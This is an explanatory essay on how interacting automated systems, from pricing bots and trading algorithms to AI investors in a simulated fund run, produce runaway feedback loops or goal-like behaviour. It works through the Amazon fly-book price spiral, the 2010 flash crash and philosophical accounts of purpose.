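# Runaway Feedback and Emergent Goal Pursuit in Interacting Automated Systems

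## The difference between a runaway loop and a pursued goal

Automated systems now react to one another with no person in between. Shops run programs that set prices by watching rivals' prices, trading firms run algorithms that respond to each other's orders in fractions of a second, and companies give work to groups of AI agents that exchange messages. Together, such systems can do things that none of them was built to do. This is usually called emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody could deduce from the components individually.

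In a runaway loop, each round of reactions enlarges the next, and nothing adjusts the process towards a particular outcome. The plunge in US share prices on 6 May 2010 was largely of this kind, and so was the contest between two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book on Amazon into the millions of dollars. In goal pursuit, the system changes its behaviour when conditions change, so that the same outcome still comes about. Anyone who has to intervene needs to know which is happening, because cutting a link stops a simple loop, whereas a system that pursues a goal may reach the same outcome by another route. Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on runaway loops, and others depend on goal pursuit.

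### Feedback, cascades and oscillation

Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. When a singer holds a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, the microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, the amplifier enlarges it, and the louder sound reaches the microphone again. This is positive feedback, because the returning sound adds to the original. The loop's gain is the factor by which each trip multiplies the sound. With a gain of 1.2, ten trips multiply the sound about sixfold, and the howl grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output. If the gain is 0.8, the sound falls to about a tenth of its original level after ten trips, and nobody notices it.

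Negative feedback counteracts a change. For example, a thermostat turns the furnace on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so a fall in temperature turns on the heat that reverses it.

A cascade is a disturbance that spreads because each affected part affects others. It may have no loop, as in a row of falling dominoes, where the last domino does nothing to the first. A bank run is a cascade with a loop, because withdrawals frighten other depositors into withdrawing, which frightens still more depositors.

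Oscillation, a swing back and forth around some value, often comes from negative feedback that acts too strongly or too late. Suppose the water in a shower is 4 degrees too cold, and the bather turns the tap and warms it by 6. It is now 2 degrees too hot. If the bather keeps overcorrecting in that proportion, the water is next 1 degree too cold, and the swings die out. If the bather had first warmed it by 10 degrees and kept to that proportion, the water would be 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold, and the swings would grow.

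*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further, and eventually misses the light altogether. The paper compares the machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but it shakes more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, and the water spills. The patient plainly has a goal throughout, so growing swings don't prove that a system lacks one.

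The labels "positive" and "negative" are also of little use once many parts interact. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby gave the example of four parts that each affect the other three (cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things). These parts form twenty separate circuits: six that join two parts, eight that pass through three and six that pass through all four. With five parts the number is 84. Ashby added that even full knowledge of all twenty circuits leaves the behaviour of the whole partly unknown. The same parts also behave differently when someone connects them differently, so inspecting every pricing program in a market is not enough to show how the market will behave.

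### Romeo and the iron filings

The best-known statement of what separates goal pursuit from mere attraction comes from the American psychologist William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), he compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, although a short way round the edge would bring them to the metal. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet while nothing blocks him, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds some other way. James wrote that the filings' path is fixed and their arrival depends on accident, whereas with the lover "it is the end which is fixed".

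He made the same comparison with an underwater example. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water, and if someone inverts a water-filled jar over them, they get stuck under its bottom. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and meets the glass, but then it explores, swims back down, and comes out under the rim. Simple attraction doesn't easily explain this detour, because for part of the way the frog moves away from the air.

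The physiologists James cited tested this contrast by taking away an animal's usual means of producing a result and seeing whether it still produced it. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. They then amputated that foot and applied the acid again. If the acid merely triggered a fixed movement, the stump should wave about uselessly. Sometimes it did, but many frogs paused and then wiped the spot with the left foot.

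James also took the choice of means to a fixed end as the mark of a mind. Most of the systems discussed here do not warrant that conclusion, and the behavioural half of his contrast is useful without it.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth and his co-authors tried to define purpose without referring to a mind. They proposed to study only an object's inputs and outputs, and to call its behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. They argued that a clock doesn't meet this definition because its movement isn't directed to any final condition, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A gun doesn't meet it either, since its owner can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does. Unlike the clock and the gun, it steers by its error, the gap between where it points and where the target is. They suggested that all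 purposeful behaviour requires this kind of negative feedback.

The account's great merit is that it explains behaviour by its end without requiring the future to cause the present, because the error signal exists now. But the paper is not quite consistent. It also describes a snake that strikes too fast for any signal from the prey to correct the movement, and it classifies the strike as purposeful behaviour *without* feedback.

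The obvious objection is that this makes a thermostat purposeful. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already addressed this problem in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), where he compared a thermostat with a candle flame. A flame bent by a gust straightens when the gust ends, but it does nothing to counter the gust, whereas a thermostat offsets a cold wind while the wind is still blowing. Perry thought this a real difference, and saw nothing absurd in calling the set temperature "good" for the house. He still preferred to reserve the word "purpose" for adjustment that can itself be modified. A thermostat always follows the same rule, and the constant temperature it produces is never a reason for changing that rule.

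After the 1943 paper, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the cybernetic account at length. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in 1950, with some exasperation, that he objected to nearly everything in the paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes an example from their reply in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls steers the car. On the open road it makes very little difference, but if the man runs up a flight of stairs, a human driver can get out and follow him on foot, which a steering mechanism cannot do.

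*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews cases that more recent critics have raised against the feedback definition. The definition includes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side and returns after a push, though hardly anyone wants to say that the marble has a goal. It also wrongly excludes a salmon swimming towards its native stream after the stream has dried up, since no signal from the goal can be guiding the fish. Another problem is that behaviour often fits several goals at once. Plankton rise and sink over the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant, but many other things in the water vary with the light. Larry Wright, a philosopher who used the case in the 1970s, pointed out that an experimenter can use lamps to change the light alone and see which of these things the plankton follow.

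Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if the processes in question share some internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the goal. Otherwise, people may be projecting it onto whatever reminds them of themselves. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Mistakes in action* that biologists have not settled the matter. They propose separating being goal-directed from *having* a goal, so that an observer can describe the behaviour first and look for its mechanism afterwards. Their example is blood clotting, which starts when needed, stops when done, and can go wrong by blocking a healthy artery, even though nobody thinks platelets have goals.

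### A matter of degree

For judging interacting machines, a yes-or-no definition of goal pursuit is less useful than a graded measure of how many kinds of obstacle the system can get past while still reaching the same outcome.

Philosophers usually start with two properties, persistence and plasticity. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines persistence as the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity as the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Even the marble has both, so harder obstacles are a better way to tell a runaway loop from a pursued goal.

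| System and outcome | Gets past | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Iron filings reaching a magnet | nothing in the way | a card |
| Marble reaching the bottom of a bowl | a push, a new starting point | a ridge partway down |
| Thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees | a cold wind that keeps blowing | a dead furnace |
| Headless frog removing acid | in many frogs, the loss of the usual foot | the loss of both hind feet, probably |
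| Romeo reaching Juliet | a wall, and most of what one could put behind it | very little short of force |

James's frogs show that goal pursuit can vary by small steps within one animal. A frog with only its spinal cord intact can wipe away acid but stays on its back if turned over. A frog that also keeps its cerebellum and medulla can right itself, but it slides off a board that is tilted under it. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres jumps over obstacles or swerves past them. Goal pursuit does not begin at any single cut. Okasha makes a similar point about real and "as if" intentions, that a distinction can have borderline cases and still have clear ones on either side.

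The observer has to name the outcome before testing, because a vague one ("the market keeps going") survives almost any obstacle. A high score also does not reveal the mechanism behind the behavior. *Portia* spiders, for example, make long detours to reach prey, even losing sight of it on the way. According to experiments that Okasha cites, they do this by following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they look as if they had planned the route. The detours matter a good deal to someone who wants to stop the spider, but predicting what it will do in a place without such lines depends on the rule.

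### Three places where a goal may sit

The conclusion that a goal exists, even if correct, is incomplete until it specifies whose goal it is. The goal may belong to one participant, the designer, or the participants as a group.

An office might have heating set to 23 degrees and a separate cooling unit set to 20. At 21 degrees, the heating warms the room while the cooling unit chills it. Each raises its output in response to the other's until both run at full power all day. Each unit has the goal of reaching its set temperature, and the designers had the goal of a comfortable office. Together the units use a lot of electricity, but the combined system has no goal of doing so. If the heating is switched off, the cooling unit soon has little heat to remove. Electricity consumption drops, and nothing in the building acts to bring it back up.

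Much of the confusion in this subject comes from attributing a goal in one of these places to another. Saying "the building is trying to waste power" attributes the purposefulness of the two units to the pair. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the electricity supplier had bribed a technician to choose those settings, the pair would still be a runaway loop, but it would be false to say "it was only feedback, so nobody intended it."

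A designer's goal neither guarantees that the machine has a goal nor rules it out. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no existing software agent sets its own goals without some overall goal that its developers fixed beforehand. This claim is about where goals come from. A torpedo also gets its goal from its makers, but it still pursues that goal by turning when the target does. A clock's makers had a purpose too, but the clock has no goal of its own.

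Collectives can have goals that no member has. The frog under the jar is a collective of cells, and presumably none of its nerve cells is looking for air. An observer can credit the whole frog with that goal because its parts compensate. If one route is blocked, the rest of the animal produces another. A market or a group of AI agents must also compensate in this way before an observer can credit it with a goal. Di Paolo (2006) remarked in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a lecture on Ashby, that a stable system can seem either to obey its nature blindly or to be very skilled at recovering its balance, depending on the point of view. Watching the system undisturbed will not show which description fits.

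### The order of the judgement

The steps below start with what an observer can learn from records alone, then move to interventions. The overheated office is the example.

1. Trace the loop. Find out which unit reacts to which, and whether each round of reactions enlarges the next.
2. Examine the end state. Full power may be only the point at which the machines ran out of capacity.
3. Change the conditions. Turn one unit off, or move its setting, and see whether anything acts to restore the old consumption.
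4. Look for a beneficiary. The electricity supplier gains, so ask whether it had any hand in the settings.
5. Halt the process. Shut both units down for a day and watch who or what starts them again, and by what means.
6. Ask whether it is hardening. If the landlord has since bought a bigger boiler and signed a long supply contract on the strength of last year's bills, the waste has acquired reasons to continue that it did not have at the start.

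## Tracing the loop and measuring its gain

To trace a loop, an observer uses records to list what each participant reads, what it changes in response, by how much, and after what delay. The observer then draws an arrow from each participant to any other that takes its output as input. If following the arrows leads back to the starting participant, there is a loop, and multiplying the responses along it gives its gain.

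A response in the opposite direction counts as negative, and two negatives cancel. The loop in the overheated office has two negative responses, because harder cooling makes the room colder and a colder room makes the heating work harder. Its gain is therefore positive, even though each thermostat opposes change. The gain of a simple loop, including its sign, predicts what happens to a small disturbance.

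| Gain per round | The disturbance |
|---|---|
| above 1 | grows in one direction |
| between 0 and 1 | fades steadily |
| between −1 and 0 | swings from side to side and fades |
| below −1 | swings from side to side and grows |

### A book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book. Used copies started at $35.54. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) lists the two new copies at $1,730,045.91 from the seller profnath and $2,198,177.95 from bordeebook. Both sellers had thousands of customer ratings. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out each seller's pricing rule from the ratios between the prices.

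Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The gain is the product of the two factors, about 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by almost 27%. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds give $3,536,675, which is within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten rounds give $23,698,697. The listing peaked at $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the two factors can explain the $41 difference. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, which is consistent with ten daily rounds.

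At this gain the price doubles in just under three days, so a spiral that began at an ordinary $135 would have taken about 41 days to reach the price the researcher first saw. Nobody seems to have noticed during that time, which is less surprising for a book that few people look up.

Each rule made sense on its own. By undercutting its rival by a fraction of a percent, profnath stayed the cheapest seller of a new copy and gave up almost no money. Bordeebook's reason for always charging more is less clear. Eisen's preferred explanation is that it didn't have the book. If a customer trusted its long record of good ratings enough to pay extra, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send that on, and its 27% higher price would cover the cost and leave a profit. Neither plan works at $2 million, so the spiral defeated the purpose of both rules and left both sellers worse off.

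To keep the product below 1 against profnath's 0.17% undercut, bordeebook would have had to mark the book up by less than about 0.17%. Alternatively, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook's existing markup by more than 21%. Even then, prices would have fallen toward zero, because each rule only multiplies the other seller's price. With a product of 0.9, the two sellers would have cut their prices by 10% a round until something else stopped them.

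Suppose instead that bordeebook had added a flat $29 to profnath's price. The gain would be 0.9983, just below 1, so the price would eventually settle. A fixed amount added every round accumulates to that amount divided by (1 − gain), which here is $29 divided by 0.0017, or about $17,000. With one round a day, the price would take more than a year to get halfway there. A gain below 1 guarantees that growth ends, but the final level may still be absurd.

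On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. The same rule that had helped raise the price also lowered it.

### Corrections that overshoot

The same arithmetic covers overcorrection, as in the shower example. Suppose a program is meant to keep 1,000 litres in a tank. Each minute it measures the deviation from 1,000 and corrects it by *k* times its size. This leaves (1 − *k*) times the old deviation, so the gain per step is 1 − *k*. In the table, the tank starts with 10 litres too many.

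| *k* | Gain | Deviation at each step, in litres | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.6 | steady return |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.6 | shrinking swings |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 | growing swings |

The best value is 1, which removes the whole deviation in one step. At 2, the swings stop dying out, and at 2.2, the tank is 62 litres off after ten steps.

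All this assumes a fresh reading. If the program acts on the level from a minute ago, *k* = 1 no longer clears the deviation. The level goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and repeats that cycle forever. With *k* = 1.5, which was safe before, it goes 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36. The slower sensor alone has turned shrinking swings into growing ones. An observer who records the size of every response but none of the delays will get this case wrong.

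### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news in that time could explain the swing. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, produced jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share trading. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study in the *Journal of Finance* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's sequence of events at length.

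The sequence starts with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The press soon identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It used an automated program set to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, and according to the report the program ignored both price and time.

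High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They hold what they buy only briefly, and they soon resold it. Their resales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume raised the program's target. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) called this a negative feedback loop, presumably because the outcome was bad. Technically, it is positive feedback, since selling led to more selling.

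We can use the 9% rule to roughly estimate how strong this loop was. If each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the first sale, it adds *m* to the volume and raises the program's next target by 0.09 × *m*, which is the loop's gain. If the first buyer keeps the contract, *m* is 1 and the gain is just 0.09. The gain exceeds 1 only when each contract changes hands more than 11 times.

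That is plausible at the worst moment. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13. High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. We can't calculate *m* from these figures, because nobody can tell which of those trades resulted from the program's sales. The volume loop was also slow. Its rule used the volume over the previous minute, so the loop can have gone round only a few times in the steepest part of the fall, while the fast traders reacted to one another many times a second.

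A second loop ran through the price. As prices fell, buyers withdrew their orders, and with fewer orders waiting, each sale pushed the price down further. By 2:45:28 the E-mini market had waiting buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The report describes two liquidity crises, meaning shortages of people willing to take the other side of a trade. The first was in the E-mini. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall by buying cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares. The second crisis hit individual shares, and it got worse after the E-mini had begun to recover. Falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level, and there were hardly any buyers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a working paper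 with the same main title, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.

By then the E-mini was recovering. An automatic rule had paused its trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers then came back, and by 3:08 it was close to its earlier price.

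### The trading records and the critics

Kirilenko and his co-authors used the audit trail, which identifies the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour, and used the three days before the crash to identify 16 as high-frequency traders. To test whether these traders behaved differently while prices were collapsing, they compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in the price. The relationship between the two did not differ significantly from the previous days. The slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day without building up large positions, did change their pattern.

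The size of the order overwhelmed these middlemen. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, while the order was to sell 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell considerably further as they did so. They also tended to sell just before price drops on ordinary days, when they made about a third of all sales that filled a waiting buy order at the best price, but 55% of the last such sales before that price dropped.

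If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the fastest traders followed the same rules as on the quiet days before, and the result was different because the load was different. That makes it harder to blame a faulty algorithm. However, a test that detects no change is weaker than proof that there was none. The audit trail also omits orders that traders withdrew before anyone filled them, and such withdrawals are a large part of how a market empties. The study is not a wholly independent check on the regulators either, because Kirilenko worked at the CFTC and the official report drew in part on an early version of the paper.

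CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the emphasis on a single seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume would fall below 9% when volume was climbing. If volume nearly doubles each minute, 9% of the last minute is about 5% of this one. CME had an interest in defending its market, but official figures support its claim that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising, since the program had sold only about 35,000 by 2:45. The program followed the same rule during the collapse and the recovery, but more traders were willing to buy during the recovery.

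Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex analyses market data, rejected the official account of what triggered the crash. In Euromoney's *Securities trading* he blamed a trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of waiting buy orders. He also disputed that the selling program ignored price. Flood reports in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the program belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, and had handled much larger trades without trouble. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed the fund and the broker and was confident of its description.

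Menkveld and Yueshen offer a further explanation in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. They present evidence, which they call suggestive, that arbitrage between markets broke down and left the fund with only the buyers in the market where it was selling. An article in INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar pattern among individual shares, in which the first shares whose prices diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash.

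These accounts disagree about what started the fall, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. They agree more about why it was so deep. Hunsader thought that rapid reselling had drained the market's liquidity, and Gary Gensler, then head of the CFTC, said that the fund's order needed buyers who would hold a position for more than a few seconds. Both descriptions fit a loop whose gain was high because very few contracts reached buyers who would keep them. But a large enough sale can also move a price a long way with little feedback. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the 2010 crash with other falls that followed very large sales, such as the one in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was selling off a rogue trader's positions. Distinguishing the effect of a large sale from that of a high gain requires an estimate of the gain that does not depend on the size of the crash.

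### Estimating the gain of a whole market

Two groups have tried to measure this gain for the E-mini. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used a model from earthquake research in which each shock makes aftershocks more likely. In their version, each price change can set off further price changes. The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number that one change sets off directly. It is the gain of the market's feedback on itself, with the usual threshold at 1.

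On average, one outside event leads to *n* direct descendants, *n*² in the next generation, *n*³ in the one after, and *n*/(1 − *n*) in total. The share of all price changes that come from feedback is therefore *n*. Filimonov and Sornette estimated that outside information accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 and less than 30% from 2007 on. This means *n* rose from about 0.3 to above 0.7, and the average number of descendants per outside event rose from less than 0.5 to more than 2.

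Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a ratio close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011, with no rise that automation could explain. The results differ largely because the two models make different assumptions about how long a price change keeps influencing later ones. Filimonov and Sornette fitted their model to stretches of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the influence fades quickly, so a reaction that came hours later counted as outside news. Hardiman and his co-authors let the influence fade slowly, over as long as a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), so their model counts late reactions as part of the loop. They also found that related price changes came steadily closer together in time over the years, so on their figures automation made the loop faster but not stronger.

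Small errors in *n* matter a great deal when it is close to 1. At *n* = 0.9, an outside event leads to ten price changes in total, itself included, and at 0.99 it leads to a hundred. Because Filimonov and Sornette's model counts price changes without regard to their direction or size, a ratio near 1 means that price changes are triggering more price changes, not that prices will fall.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

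The gain in the book example stayed the same for at least ten days. In most systems the gain depends on conditions, and it tends to rise when things are already going badly. Aldrich and colleagues built a small simulation that shows this. Two fast traders follow a fixed rule. If the price has dropped by two ticks (the smallest steps a price can take) over the last two periods, they sell to every waiting buyer at the best price and move their own orders one tick lower. They do the reverse after a rise. A third participant represents everyone else and trades or places orders at random. The researchers counted a move of about 5% within a minute, up or down, as a crash. They ran each setting 100 times and varied how often the third participant got to act. In a second series, they tilted its trades towards selling to imitate the fund.

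| Chance that ordinary traders act in a given period | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The fast traders follow the same rule in every row. Between the second row and the third, the partial departure of ordinary traders raises the crash rate by 34 percentage points, whereas the extra selling adds 11 points in one row and 9 in the other. This simplified model can't establish what happened in 2010, because its fast traders are designed to chase the price. It does show why a gain measured on a calm morning is a poor guide to the gain that afternoon, when some ordinary traders may have left.

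Loops can also run through channels that nobody thought to include in the diagram. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that on 6 May, some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were late to reach the public price feed. The delay began at about the time of the crash. When it reached 90 seconds, the feed started to label these trades as late, and prices recovered soon afterwards. The heavy trading may simply have delayed the reports. But if traders withdrew because they saw mismatched prices, then trading slowed the data, bad data drove out buyers, and the thinner market fell faster. The three authors called the idea preliminary and could not test it because the firms' algorithms are secret.

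Even a complete diagram with the right gain doesn't show whether someone is driving the loop on purpose, as with the bribed technician in the office. If bordeebook's owner had picked 1.270589 to drive the price up, perhaps to inflate the value of his stock on paper, the ten rounds would have looked the same. Hunsader suspected that the trader who dumped the 3,000 contracts "may have been trying to make an impact", and US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that helped cause the crash.

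## Deciding whether a stable end state is a goal

Runaway growth always stops somewhere. In the overheated office, it stops at full power. If bordeebook had added a flat $29 to its rival's price, the two Amazon sellers' prices would have stopped rising at about $17,000. Many systems have stable end states but no goal, so repeatedly arriving at the same state doesn't show that a system was aiming for it.

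### Fixed points, cycles and basins

A system at a fixed point stays there unless something disturbs it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at a fixed point, and so is a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl. After a small nudge, the first marble rolls back and the second rolls away, so only the first is at an attractor. The attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it, which here is the inside of the bowl up to the rim.

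An attractor can also be a cycle. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the furnace on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, so the room's temperature moves back and forth between the two. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature soon returns to the same cycle.

Some repeating patterns don't recover like this. The water tank with the minute-old reading repeated the deviations 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0. If someone pours in 5 extra litres at the second step, the deviations become 10, 15, 5, −10, −15, −5. The tank then repeats those numbers instead of returning to the old cycle, so the old cycle is not an attractor.

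### Pushing the state and changing the mechanism

The marble and the thermostat both recover from a brief disturbance. To tell them apart, an observer has to change how the system works, or what surrounds it, and see whether it still produces the same outcome. If someone puts a wedge under one side of the bowl, the marble settles at the new lowest point and doesn't return to the old one. If a steady cold wind cools the house, the thermostat still brings the room back to the set temperature.

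The two sellers with the flat $29 markup behave like the marble. If someone resets their prices to $50 or to a million dollars, the prices creep back to about $17,000. But if profnath starts to undercut by 1% instead of 0.17%, the prices settle at $2,900, and neither program does anything to restore the old figure.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) don't count a thermostat as an agent by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a unit that cools, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit.

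An outcome can also persist when conditions change even if the system doesn't adjust. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks hot water as well as cold, but it wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues use such a rock to explain why they look for adaptation. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. Heading right gets it the cheese in 70% of trials. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, heading right works in only 30% of trials. A mouse that has had time to learn this heads left instead, and still usually ends up on the right.

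### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of starting configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The system doesn't need a separate part that does the optimizing. Builders, bricks and a building site together form one optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put up another the next day. A tree also qualifies, since it grows back after losing a branch. Billiard balls don't, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't either, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring spilled water back.

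One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program adjusts the new number and can still reach 1.414. Flint's basin includes every number the computer can store, which is too broad. An overwritten guess of −1 leads to −1.414, where the expression is also zero. A guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero, so the program makes no adjustment. The program therefore has more than one end state, and the disturbance can determine which one it reaches.

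Like the feedback definition of purpose, this definition includes marbles, and Flint accepts that. He calls a ball in a valley a weak optimizing system, and says that adding a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom makes a stronger one, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the same problem, also accepts that attractors are optimizers, and treats agents as the more interesting class.

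This is consistent, but predicting whether a barrier will work requires distinguishing the ball from the robot. Flint's measure of robustness helps because it counts the kinds of disturbance a system can absorb as well as their size. He also suggests asking whether a tiny change can give the system a new target that it reaches just as reliably. A thermostat can be given a new target by turning its dial, but no change that small would do the same for a ball in a valley.

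However, the pricing programs pass this second test without having a goal. Changing $29 to $15 in bordeebook's program moves the resting price from about $17,000 to about $8,800, and the new price is just as stable. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in general, intervening almost anywhere in a system changes its outcome, so such a change doesn't identify which part is the agent.

### A run on a fund

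When the participants have goals of their own, they may settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They may all still prefer another outcome that they could reach only by changing together.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, tested AI investors in a game of this kind. Fifty investors each hold a $1 share in a fund. Thirty of them can either redeem, which means taking out their dollar now, or stay, and the other twenty always stay. For each dollar it pays out, the fund has to sell $1.25 of its assets, and those who stay bear the loss. What remains is then multiplied by 2*θ*, where *θ* is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays gets

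(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ* dollars.

At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, $1 if 20 others do, and $0.79 if all 29 others do. There are two equilibria, one where everyone expects the others to stay, so they all stay and get $1.20, and one where everyone expects a run, so they all redeem and get $1. The tipping point is 20 redemptions by others, below which staying is better and above which redeeming is better. When *θ* is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying is.

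The researchers put two kinds of AI in the role of the thirty. The first used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. The second was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the game and an instruction to maximize its own return. In another version of the game, the fund either doubles its money, with probability *θ*, or defaults and pays nothing to those who stayed. The average return is unchanged, so in theory this should make no difference.

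| *θ* | Theory | Q-learning | Q-learning with defaults | Language models, with or without defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | all redeem | all redeem | all redeem | all redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | either | all redeem | nearly all redeem | mixed |
| 0.56 to 0.76 | either | all stay | nearly all redeem | mixed |
| 0.76 to about 0.85 | all stay | all stay | most redeem | all stay |

Without defaults, each Q-learning investor behaved as if the others chose by coin toss. With defaults, the Q-learning investors ran even on sound funds. The paper attributes this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops a learner from trying something again. At *θ* = 0.8, staying pays $1.60 on average if everyone stays. Each default cuts a learner's estimate of that payoff by 10%, so five in a row would lower it to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from redeeming. The learner then redeems,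 and it discovers that staying was better only if it happens to stay at random. By the end of the half million training rounds, it made fewer than 1% of its choices at random. Each investor that stops staying also makes staying less profitable for the rest.

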